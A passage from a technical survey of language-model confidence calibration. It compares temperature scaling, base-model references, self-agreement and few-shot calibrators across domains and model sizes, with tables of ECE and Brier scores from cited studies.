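Averaged over the five models, calibration error fell for every score and every pair of domains. Agreement among samples gave the most consistent results. With this score, a map fitted on MMLU reduced the error by 31% on SQuAD 2.0 and 34% on TruthfulQA, compared with 59% and 45% for maps fitted on those datasets themselves. A map fitted on SQuAD 2.0 reduced the error on TruthfulQA by 50%, slightly more than TruthfulQA's own map.

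Yeh and colleagues explain such cases by the direction of the errors. The models were overconfident on all three datasets. A map fitted to a source with strong, consistent overconfidence makes a decisive correction, which can work better on a target than a map fitted to the target's own weaker pattern. This fits the temperature results, where a borrowed temperature worked when the source and target needed correction in the same direction. It doesn't explain the example from SQuAD 2.0 to TruthfulQA, though, because the models were equally overconfident on both, by 33 percentage points according to the agreement score. The difference between 50% and 45% is also about as large as the variation between models, so it may not be a real effect.

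The three datasets are a fairly easy test of transfer because the models' average accuracy differed by at most 23 points between them (72% on MMLU, 56% on SQuAD 2.0 and 49% on TruthfulQA). For Qwen3, transferring the correction also helped in every case with a gap of up to 21 points.

The comparison also favours the corrected answers. Yeh and colleagues measured the error in how confident the text sounded before and after rewriting. The original answers sounded confident whether they were right or wrong, so a rewrite guided by agreement among samples benefits from a better score as well as from the map. The cross-domain tests don't separate the two effects. A comparison with rewrites based on the uncorrected agreement score would be needed to show that the map from another domain helped.

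The averages may also hide harm to individual models. With a map from SQuAD 2.0, for example, error on MMLU fell by an average of 30%, but the standard deviation across the five models was 17 points. The MMLU figures are hard to compare with one another because the percentage and absolute reductions imply starting errors ranging from 0.18 to 0.33, depending on the source of the map.

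## Can a correction be built for new domains with few or no labels?

A developer who uses a model in a new domain often has plenty of questions from that domain but few or no correct answers to them. Several methods published since 2024 try to build a correction from these data. Unlabelled data alone can't guarantee good calibration, so a method that uses no labels from the new domain has to assume that the model's accuracy is related to something the developer can observe, and it fails where that relationship doesn't hold.

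### Predicting the temperature from the question

A language model's hidden state is the list of numbers a layer of its network computes at each token. The last layer's hidden state determines the logits, and two methods from 2024 use it to predict how much to lower the model's confidence.

#### Thermometer

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to predict the temperature a task needs. The training uses labelled questions from many other tasks:

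1. Take a batch of questions from one task and record the language model's last hidden state for each.
2. Let the small network turn each hidden state into a positive number, and average these numbers to get the task's temperature.
3. Divide the logits by this temperature, calculate the log loss on the correct answers, and adjust the small network to reduce it.
4. Repeat with batches from the other tasks.

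For a new task, the developer runs only the first two steps, which need no labels, and gets one temperature for the whole task. A variant sets a separate temperature for each question using only that question, but its calibration was slightly worse.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 Chat 7B. For each of the 57 MMLU subjects, they trained the small network on the other 56 and tested it on that subject. They also trained the network on six datasets with free-form answers and tested it on six others, using a yes/no check of the model's own answer as the confidence score.

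| Correction | ECE, MMLU | Brier score, MMLU | ECE, free-form | Brier score, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.191 | 0.127 | 0.198 |
| One temperature from the other tasks | 0.119 | 0.166 | 0.071 | 0.183 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.162 | 0.065 | 0.182 |
| Temperature from the task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.161 | 0.029 | 0.178 |

Thermometer lowered ECE on all 57 subjects, but a single temperature pooled from the other tasks achieved most of that improvement, and Thermometer's Brier score was barely better. On 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a more varied collection, the difference between the two methods was within noise for Llama 2. With FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer had lower ECE than the pooled temperature on 20 of the 23 tasks.

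Thermometer assumes that the hidden features that accompany overconfidence in the training tasks also accompany it in the new task. This assumption is easy to satisfy on MMLU, where holding out college chemistry still leaves high school chemistry in the training data. Thermometer also improved calibration in a harder test, when trained on BIG-bench and applied to MMLU, and in the reverse direction. It beat a temperature fitted on the target task's own labels when fewer than about 30 labels were available.

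Later researchers have objected mainly to what the method requires. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, left the method out of their comparison because it depends on one particular model's hidden states and is ambiguous for labels that span several tokens. Users of closed models can't access hidden states, so they can't apply the method.

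#### Adaptive temperature scaling

In a written answer, only a few tokens carry the facts, and most of the others are easy to predict. A single temperature fitted on whole responses therefore depends mostly on tokens that matter little. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts a temperature for every token. One extra network layer takes the hidden states as input and outputs a number that rescales all the logits for the next token, so the most likely token stays the same.

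They trained this layer on Alpaca instructions with responses written by GPT-4. When the model's top token matches the next token in the response, they use the usual log loss. When it doesn't, the target is an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, so mistakes always push confidence down. On MMLU, this loss gave Llama 2 7B an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.226 with log loss alone.

| Model and test | ECE: none → one temperature → adaptive | Brier score: none → one temperature → adaptive |
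|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.298 → 0.270 → 0.125 | 0.313 → 0.295 → 0.227 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 → 0.492 → 0.197 | 0.480 → 0.463 → 0.264 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.150 → 0.065 → 0.061 | 0.200 → 0.185 → 0.200 |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 → 0.269 → 0.254 | 0.311 → 0.308 → 0.303 |

The adaptive version lowered ECE in all nine combinations of model and test, although Alpaca has little in common with the tests. On TriviaQA, however, it left Llama 2 13B's Brier score unchanged, while a single temperature improved it.

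The method assumes that the hidden states before a wrong token in a written response resemble those before a wrong answer to a question. Its loss also suits overconfident models and could do harm in a domain where the model is underconfident. The tests weren't entirely blind, because Xie and colleagues had seen results on the test sets while exploring how much weight the loss should give to mistakes. They found that more weight helped on MMLU but hurt on TriviaQA.

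In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) classify adaptive temperature scaling as a supervised method, and they criticise such methods for relying on human labels and generalising poorly. The nine results are some evidence against the criticism of poor generalisation, but they come from models released in 2023.

#### How far do hidden states carry over?

Hidden states contain information about whether an answer will be right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027; first posted July 2026) trained linear probes on five open-weight models. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers into a probability. Before the model answered, the best probes had an ECE 0.18 lower than the model's stated confidence on factual questions and 0.20 lower on logic, but only 0.01 lower on maths.

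These probes learned from labelled answers in the same domain. Kale then trained a second predictor to estimate, before the model answers, what a probe would output afterwards. Kale claims transfer for this predictor only to new datasets within a domain, such as from one set of factual questions to another. This claim does not support applying a probe fitted on factual questions to maths.

### Recognising the domain from its questions

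A model can be well calibrated on average but not on any particular subject. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) gives an example in which a model's ECE was 0.02 on a mix of five MMLU subjects but higher on each subject alone, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the mix.

One method trains a second language model, LLaMA 7B, to estimate the first model's accuracy on a domain from 20 unlabelled questions. The second model predicts the share of right answers among those above each of ten confidence cut-offs from 0.1 to 1. The method then joins these ten points with straight lines to form a precision curve.

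A developer can convert the curve into a calibration map by subtraction. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.6 and their predicted precision is 80%, so 80 should be right. If 60 of them have a confidence above 0.8 and a predicted precision of 90%, 54 of the 60 should be right. That leaves 26 right answers among the 40 with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, so the corrected confidence for those 40 is 26/40, or 0.65.

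To train the second model, Li and colleagues created 20,000 artificial domains by mixing labelled subjects in random proportions, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology. They calculated the true precision curve for each mixture and penalised overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate leads a system to trust answers it should reject.

The table shows average ECE on 2,000 new mixtures. The XNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and each of its 150 domains pairs one of ten genres with one of 15 languages.

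| Correction | PaLM 2-L, XNLI | PaLM 2-L, MMLU | LLaMA 65B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| Temperature from 20 labelled target examples | 0.094 | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Temperature from all the training domains | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Few-shot recalibrator | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.074 |

The recalibrator had the lowest average ECE each time, but it was less reliable on individual mixtures. For PaLM 2-L on MMLU, the uncorrected probabilities had a lower ECE than the recalibrated ones on 38% of the mixtures.

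Fitting a temperature on 20 labels made all three averages worse, but fitting one on 16 labels was the best method in the audit of 448 transfers. The difference is probably mostly because the judges in that audit were badly miscalibrated, so even a rough temperature helped, while the models in the 20-label test had little calibration error to remove. Li and colleagues also chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on the 20 examples, and ECE is noisy with so few answers per bin.

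Most of these tests used new mixtures of familiar subjects. In a harder test, Li and colleagues kept ten XNLI domains out of training and used the predicted curve to choose a cut-off above which at least 90% of answers should be right. The cut-off met this goal on 74% of mixtures of the unseen domains, compared with 63% for a cut-off based on the average curve. This is encouraging, but for every unseen domain, training included the same genre in at least one other language.

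The recalibrator relies on the first model being about as accurate on a new domain as it was on similar-looking training questions. If the domain is unlike anything in training, or its questions are much harder than the training questions they resemble, the correction may be wrong, and 20 unlabelled questions will not reveal the error.

### Using the base model as a reference

Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so two methods use the base model's confidence in place of labels.

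#### DACA

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities close to the base model's on unlabelled questions. For each question, the loss is:

L(T) = −Σ (base model's probability of the option) × ln(post-trained model's probability of the option at temperature T)

This is log loss with the base model's probabilities in place of the correct answer. Minimising it over all the questions makes T too high when the two models prefer different answers.

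Suppose a question has two options, A and B. The post-trained model gives B a probability of 0.90, while the base model gives it 0.30. The loss would be lowest if the post-trained model's probability for B fell to 0.30. But raising the temperature T only moves that probability toward 0.5, never below it, so the loss keeps falling as T grows, and the best T for this question is infinite. Each question like this pulls up the temperature shared by all the questions.

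Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, as long as the base model gives the post-trained model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. This condition isn't sufficient when there are more than two options. For example, the best T can be finite if the base model's most probable option is a close second under the post-trained model.

The extra softening is usually a mistake. The base model's 0.70 is its estimate of how often its own answer, A, is right. Post-training tends to make a model more accurate, so when the two models disagree, the post-trained model's answer is usually right more often than the base model's low probability for it implies. Matching that probability would make the post-trained model underconfident.

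Luo and colleagues' method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. It lowered average ECE across the MMLU subjects from 0.237 to 0.086 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.129 to 0.078 for Llama 3 70B. Temperatures fitted on labels did slightly worse, at 0.097 and 0.084, probably because each subject has few validation questions.

The reference can even be unrelated to the model being corrected. GPT-4o has no public base model, so Luo and colleagues used three small base models from other developers as references on a set of medical questions. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. The best-calibrated of the three base models gave the lowest ECE.

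DACA assumes that the reference model is calibrated on the target domain, and that a temperature fitted on questions where the models agree also suits questions where they disagree. The questions where they disagree are probably harder, and the post-trained model may be more overconfident on them, so the temperature could be too low for those questions.

#### BaseCal

Tan and colleagues extended the idea to free-form answers. In the simpler version of BaseCal, the post-trained model writes an answer, the base model computes the probability of each token in it, and the average of these probabilities is the confidence.

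Running a second model for every answer is expensive, so the other version approximates the base model's hidden states:

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled questions and the post-trained model's answers, and record their last hidden states at every token.
2. Fit a linear projection from the post-trained model's hidden states to the base model's, minimising the squared difference.
3. For a new answer, project the post-trained model's hidden states and pass them through the base model's output layer to get token probabilities.
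4. Average the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

The table shows ECE for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and three sets of free-form questions.

| Test | Uncorrected | Base model | Projection | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |

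The projection matched the base model closely on all four datasets. On MMLU and TriviaQA, this worked almost as well as using labels. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, the base model's scores were far from calibrated, so copying them left a large error. The assumption that a base model is calibrated can therefore hold for one set of factual questions and fail for another.

Tan and colleagues also trained the projection on one dataset and tested it on others, using four sets of free-form questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average ECE was almost the same as when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. With a temperature fitted using labels, ECE rose by an average of 0.089.

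BaseCal was more stable in this test, which they take as a clear win, but a borrowed temperature was probably better calibrated on average. On the datasets where each was fitted, ECE averaged 0.063 for the temperature and 0.203 for BaseCal's projection. After transfer, the temperature's ECE would average roughly 0.15, still lower than the projection's 0.20.

Base models may also be a poor reference for models that reason at length before answering. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested. This fits the earlier finding that base models lose their good calibration on maths when they reason first.

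### Asking each question twice

Zollo and colleagues replace the missing labels with the model's agreement with itself. Their method, BASC, has a simple version that works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled question, let the model answer and record a confidence score, such as its average token probability.
2. Let it answer the same question again, and record 1 if the two final answers agree and 0 if they don't.
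3. Fit isotonic regression from the confidence scores to these ones and zeros.
4. In later use, generate one answer and apply the map to its score.

Self-consistency is the chance that another attempt would give the same answer. Comparing two answers to a single question measures it very noisily, but the noise averages out over many questions with similar scores, just as it does with right and wrong labels. Fitting the map therefore takes only two answers per question, whereas measuring each question's self-consistency accurately would take dozens.

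The remaining error has two parts. For answers with corrected confidence *c*:

|accuracy − *c*| ≤ |self-consistency − *c*| + |accuracy − self-consistency|

More unlabelled questions reduce the first term on the right but not the second. If the model repeats its answer 80% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, a map that perfectly predicts agreement still overestimates accuracy by 0.20. BASC assumes that the second term is small. Zollo and colleagues tested this assumption by sampling 100 extra answers per question and using the share that agreed as the confidence. The ECE of this share was 0.037 on maths but 0.144 on question answering, where the models more often repeated wrong answers.

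They tested nine reasoning models on five datasets, fitting each map on 400 unlabelled questions. They also tried replacing the token probability with a learned score that predicts agreement from the model's last hidden state. Each table cell gives ECE and then the Brier score.

| Test data | Uncorrected token probability | Map on token probability | Map on learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.197, 0.222 | 0.069, 0.167 | 0.083, 0.162 |
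| Same maths problems, other languages | 0.135, 0.169 | 0.081, 0.153 | 0.076, 0.139 |
| Another maths dataset | 0.101, 0.127 | 0.140, 0.153 | 0.095, 0.126 |
| Another question-answering dataset | 0.290, 0.315 | 0.180, 0.257 | 0.157, 0.244 |

Both maps helped a great deal on the dataset where they were fitted. When they were applied to a different maths dataset, the map on token probabilities did harm, and the map on the learned score made almost no difference. But the method needs no labels, so a developer can refit it on questions from the new domain instead of reusing a map fitted elsewhere. Refitting requires two full answers to each of a few hundred questions.

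### Using a few labelled examples

Even a handful of labels from the target domain gives direct evidence of whether the model is right, which unlabelled questions can't provide. But a handful gives only a rough estimate of accuracy, so methods for this setting combine the labels with information from other tasks.

#### CalibFormer

Many prompts already include labelled examples to show the model what to do, and Dhar and colleagues use these as a small validation set. As the model processes the prompt, it assigns probabilities to each example's possible labels before it reaches the true label, so a developer can see where it would have been right or wrong.

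Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with only 0.61 million parameters. At each example, it receives five numbers:

- the model's highest label probability
- its second-highest label probability
- whether its prediction on the previous example was right
- the probability it gave the true label of the previous example
- the squared error of that probability.

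CalibFormer uses this sequence to predict the probability that the model's answer to the final, unlabelled input is right. The method then finds the temperature that gives the top label this probability, which also rescales the probabilities of the other labels.

Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer once, on three language models and ten classification tasks. They then tested it on four other models and on new tasks, including detecting toxic comments, choosing when to call a tool and answering medical questions. The table shows average ECE with randomly chosen prompt examples. Both temperature columns use these same examples, but in one the model predicts their labels in prompt order, and in the other it predicts each label from a random sample of about half the other examples.

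| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, prompt order | Temperature, resampled examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

The first three models were tested on eight new tasks, and Gemini's average covers four of them. Each prompt contained five to eight examples. CalibFormer did best for all four models, but fitting a temperature on the prompt's examples removed more than half the error for Phi and Gemma. Fitting a temperature this way is a good alternative for a developer who doesn't want to run a separate calibrator.

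Dhar and colleagues tested subtracting a label prior on only one model, Phi-4 Mini, and average ECE rose from 0.257 to 0.278. The method predicts each prompt example's label with that example left out, uses these predictions to estimate the model's bias toward particular labels, and removes that bias. Dhar and colleagues suggest that the prompt examples may have been unrepresentative. Removing this bias also can't correct general overconfidence.

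CalibFormer sometimes made a well-calibrated model slightly worse. When the prompt examples were similar to the input, Qwen3.5 9B's ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.063 on a set of Amazon reviews and from 0.044 to 0.056 on medical questions. The fitted temperatures raised ECE more, to 0.073 on the reviews and at least 0.063 on the medical questions. Dhar and colleagues say that such losses are generally within the standard error and call CalibFormer a safe default, since a developer rarely knows in advance whether a model is calibrated. The averages support this for classification, where the losses were small and the gains often large.

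Most of the useful information came from the record of the model's right and wrong predictions. With only that record and the model's confidence as inputs, the calibrator's average ECE was 0.055, compared with 0.054 with all five numbers. Adding a numerical representation of each input's text raised it to 0.085, because the calibrator memorised features of its training domains. This is more direct evidence than Kale's that information about a text's content can make a correction transfer worse.

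CalibFormer assumes that the prompt's examples come from the same domain as the input, and that a given pattern of correct and incorrect predictions means much the same for a new model or task as it did in training. It also needs label probabilities, which many of the newest closed models don't return. Estimating them from 20 sampled labels worked fairly well on Phi-4 Mini, but this takes a lot of computation, especially for labels that span several tokens.

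#### BUDDY

*BUDDY* is for developers who have a large source dataset and a small one from the target domain. It learns and combines a set of calibrators on the source data, then fits separate temperatures for different groups of inputs. Finally, it adapts the result to the target domain by giving more weight to examples that a classifier rates as similar to the target data. The paper proves bounds on the error of the group temperatures and reports consistent improvements on multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

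The method assumes that both datasets come from the same task and partly overlap. This is plausible when a hospital adapts a correction fitted on medical questions from other hospitals, but not when a correction moves from maths problems to summaries.

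## How does model size change the correction?

Developers often replace a small model with a larger one from the same family, or fit a correction on a small model because it is cheaper to run. In both cases they need to know whether the larger model needs the same correction. That depends partly on the kind of confidence being corrected, because answer probabilities, generated text and stated percentages change differently as models grow.

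### Are larger models better calibrated to begin with?

#### Answer probabilities

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Larger models were better calibrated in almost every case, and the largest was very well calibrated when it could see the lettered options before choosing.

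Large models can still be poorly calibrated when the question format is awkward. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and its calibration became much worse. When models judged their own answers as True or False with no examples in the prompt, their probabilities were also poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50%.

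Newer base models show less of a size effect. In the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the larger base model in each family was not consistently better calibrated than the smaller one, but after post-training the larger model had the lower ECE in all three families.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to correct a model post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76.

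They reason that this kind of training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward, much as a low temperature would, so a high temperature can undo the effect. They called the test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might cause damage that no temperature can fix. The 7-billion-parameter model whose AUROC fell to 0.32 after reinforcement learning is a later example of such damage.

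#### Generated text

A story has no single right answer, so researchers need another definition of calibration for long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over tokens that the model generates itself, with its average log loss on text written by people. The model is calibrated if the two are equal. If entropy is higher, the model is underconfident and its text tends to become incoherent, while lower entropy tends to make the text repetitive.

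Base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, had too much entropy when continuing Wikipedia passages, stories and computer code. The excess grew as the text got longer, because each odd token becomes part of the context for the next one.

The error changed with model size roughly as a power law:

error ∝ (number of parameters)^*b*

The exponent *b* was about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces the error by about 11% on prose and by half on code.

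Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model that goes off track whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. The chance of this is proportional to *m*^(1/α − 1), where *m* is the number of training tokens and α measures how quickly token frequencies fall from the most common token to the rarest. For prose, α is about 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly reduces this chance. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33. The measured exponents are close to these predictions, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

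Developers usually correct excess entropy by generating text at a temperature below 1 or excluding unlikely tokens, and they do this about as much with large models as with small ones. Instruction tuning also lowers entropy, but reduces it too much in the largest models.

These results don't predict the correction for short answers, because a base model can be underconfident over a long passage and still have well-calibrated probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice test.

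#### Stated confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times.

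The table compares larger and smaller models of the same generation. The companies don't publish parameter counts, so the comparison relies on how they position each product.

| Larger / smaller model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% / 69.0% | 0.103 / 0.145 | 0.069 / 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 / Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% / 70.8% | 0.149 / 0.183 | 0.141 / 0.110 |
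| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 82.7% / 55.3% | 0.103 / 0.367 | 0.086 / 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash | 69.4% / 60.6% | 0.213 / 0.227 | 0.198 / 0.188 |
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 Mini | 76.6% / 72.1% | 0.117 / 0.131 | 0.067 / 0.091 |

The larger model had the better Brier score in every pair, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that scale generally improves calibration. The larger model was also more accurate each time, which weakens this evidence because higher accuracy can lower the Brier score by itself. ECE was worse for the larger model in two of the five pairs.

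Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidences scored 0.213 (lower is better). Its accuracy was 69%, and giving every answer a confidence of 69% would have scored 0.212, so its stated confidences were no more useful than a constant. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidences scored 0.103, much better than the 0.182 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy, so they did separate right answers from wrong ones.

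A newer model can also score worse than an older one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of the 15 models, behind both Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found a size effect with a different kind of stated confidence. They asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained it 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. No model got above 44%, so all eleven needed a large correction.

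Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from raising the reasoning effort, so more reasoning was not a reliable substitute for a larger model. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

Hobor and colleagues then widened the ranges. For each combination of model, effort setting and dataset, they used 30% of the responses to calculate a widening factor and applied it to the other 70%. For most combinations, the corrected ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time. They fitted and applied each factor on the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't test transfer.

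### Does the best correction depend on size or on the task?

In the study of eleven small models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Shen found that stated confidence hardly changed with size. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and test. Larger models were better calibrated mostly because they were more accurate, which brought their accuracy closer to their stated confidence.

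The Qwen2.5 family shows how model size changes the correction. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). Otherwise, its mean confidence is at most that sum.

| Qwen2.5 model | ARC: accuracy, ECE | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: accuracy, ECE | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7%, 0.497 | 0.83 | 22.4%, 0.631 | 0.86 |
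| 1.5B | 66.5%, 0.210 | 0.88 | 42.9%, 0.412 | 0.84 |
| 3B | 75.0%, 0.229 | 0.98 | 59.0%, 0.389 | 0.98 |
| 7B | 87.9%, 0.043 | 0.92 | 69.2%, 0.211 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 91.8%, 0.023 | 0.94 | 78.5%, 0.129 | 0.91 |

Accuracy was 11 to 24 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC, but the sum never changed by more than about 0.03, so the models' stated confidence was almost the same on both tests.

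The best temperature depends heavily on the task. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A temperature of 0.97 raises a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.91, while 8.94 lowers it to 0.56. For Gemma 3 4B, the best temperature was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA.

The exact temperatures are uncertain because Shen chose each one for the lowest ECE on only 200 questions. This matters little at high temperatures, because a temperature of 20 lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.53, and a temperature of 57.8 lowers it to 0.51.

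Shen concludes that the required correction depends on the task as well as the model. More precisely, it depends on the model's accuracy on the task, which size only partly determines. Gemma 3 12B is eight times larger than Qwen2.5 1.5B, but Gemma on TruthfulQA and Qwen on ARC were both right about 67% of the time and had fairly similar ECEs, at 0.262 and 0.210.

This explanation applies best to stated confidence. Token probabilities can vary more with the question, and Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks.

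Size alone is also a poor guide to the correction for token probabilities. Jin and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their best temperatures on similar questions ranged from 1.42 to 6.44. Xie and colleagues use temperatures that adapt to the model's hidden states, partly because post-training damages calibration to varying degrees.

Difficulty can reverse the direction of the correction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A temperature fitted on hard questions would therefore lower confidence on the easiest questions, where it is already too low.

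Model size affects which kind of correction can work. Shen's best temperature reached its upper limit in eight combinations of model and test, all involving models with 3 billion parameters or fewer that were right less than half the time. These models need a correction with an intercept, such as Platt scaling.

Larger models' scores were also somewhat more useful after correction. Models under 2 billion parameters had an AUROC near 0.5, while the highest values, 0.63 to 0.66, came from the largest models. However, size did not guarantee a high AUROC, since Gemma 3 12B reached only 0.51 despite answering 89.2% of ARC questions correctly.

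Shen then looked for a cut-off on the corrected scores above which, with 95% confidence, no more than 20% of answers would be wrong. With 200 labelled questions, only three of the 22 combinations had one: Qwen2.5 14B on both tests and Qwen2.5 7B on ARC. On TruthfulQA, the cut-off for the 14B model let it answer 43.6% of the questions, and 14.2% of those answers were wrong.

### Does a correction fitted on one size work on another?

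The best direct evidence comes from Thermometer, a small network that predicts a task's temperature from a model's hidden states. Shen and colleagues trained it on Llama 2 Chat 7B, then applied the temperatures it predicted for each MMLU subject to the 13B and 70B versions. They also trained it on FLAN-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, and applied its temperatures to two related models with 11 and 20 billion.

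The borrowed temperatures reportedly improved calibration in the larger models too. The plots for these models show one point per subject and no averages are given, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit carried over to the larger sizes. On FLAN-T5-XL itself, average ECE on MMLU fell from 0.181 to 0.080, a smaller drop than on Llama 2 Chat 7B.

Shen and colleagues also compared Thermometer with a single temperature pooled from the small model's other tasks. Thermometer's temperatures typically gave lower calibration errors when transferred from 7 to 13 billion parameters for Llama and from 3 to 20 billion for FLAN. This suggests that when a small model is especially overconfident on a subject, larger models in the same family tend to be too.

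A developer who uses this method needs only the small model's hidden states. But the experiment covers two model families from 2022 and 2023, whose members were probably overconfident in similar ways. If a larger model is much less overconfident than the small one, the small model's temperature can overcorrect it.

An intercept is riskier to move between model sizes because it depends on the accuracy of the model it was fitted to. Qwen2.5 0.5B was right on 34% of ARC questions, and its stated confidence was almost uninformative, so a Platt map fitted to it would give nearly every answer a confidence of about 0.34. The 14B model was right on 92%. If the map also gave its answers a confidence of about 0.34, the Brier score would be about 0.41, compared with 0.08 for full confidence in every answer. A map fitted on a domain with a very different accuracy would do the same harm.

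Kadavath and colleagues took two models of roughly equal ability, pre-trained on different data, and trained each to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, and training on the other model's record of right and wrong answers made predictions slightly worse. Such a predictor may therefore learn largely how hard a question is for models in general, which would help it carry over to another model of similar ability. The test doesn't show what happens when one model is much stronger.

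### Do stronger models have more to lose from a borrowed correction?

Larger models can learn signals of uncertainty that transfer better to other domains. When Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors on trivia alone, larger models were better at ranking arithmetic, story completion and code questions by how likely they were to answer them correctly. The predicted probabilities transferred less well than the rankings. On arithmetic, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.99, but cut the Brier score to 0.042.

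When a model's probabilities are already good, a correction borrowed from another domain also has less error to remove, so a mistake in the correction is more likely to outweigh the benefit. Afrin and Shihab's audit of language-model judges offers some evidence of this. They first tested eight mostly weak judges, then repeated the experiment with four newer ones of 7 to 9 billion parameters and one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

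| Judges | Transfers | Brier score, uncorrected | With a Platt map from another domain | With a Platt map from 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, 1.1–7B | 448 | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four, 7–9B | 224 | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

Platt maps fitted on other domains helped the first group on average but made the other judges worse. These maps were harmful in 34% of transfers for the first group and 55% for the 7–9B judges. Maps fitted on 16 labels from the target domain helped all three groups and never made Claude worse.

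All the judges scored the same answers, so the share of correct answers in each domain was the same for every judge, and the differences in the table must come from the scores the judges gave. A map that always returned the source domain's share of correct answers would give every judge the same Brier score. The borrowed maps moved partway towards that result, narrowing the range of Brier scores from 0.23–0.41 to 0.28–0.36. This helped judges that started above 0.36 and hurt those that started near or below 0.28.

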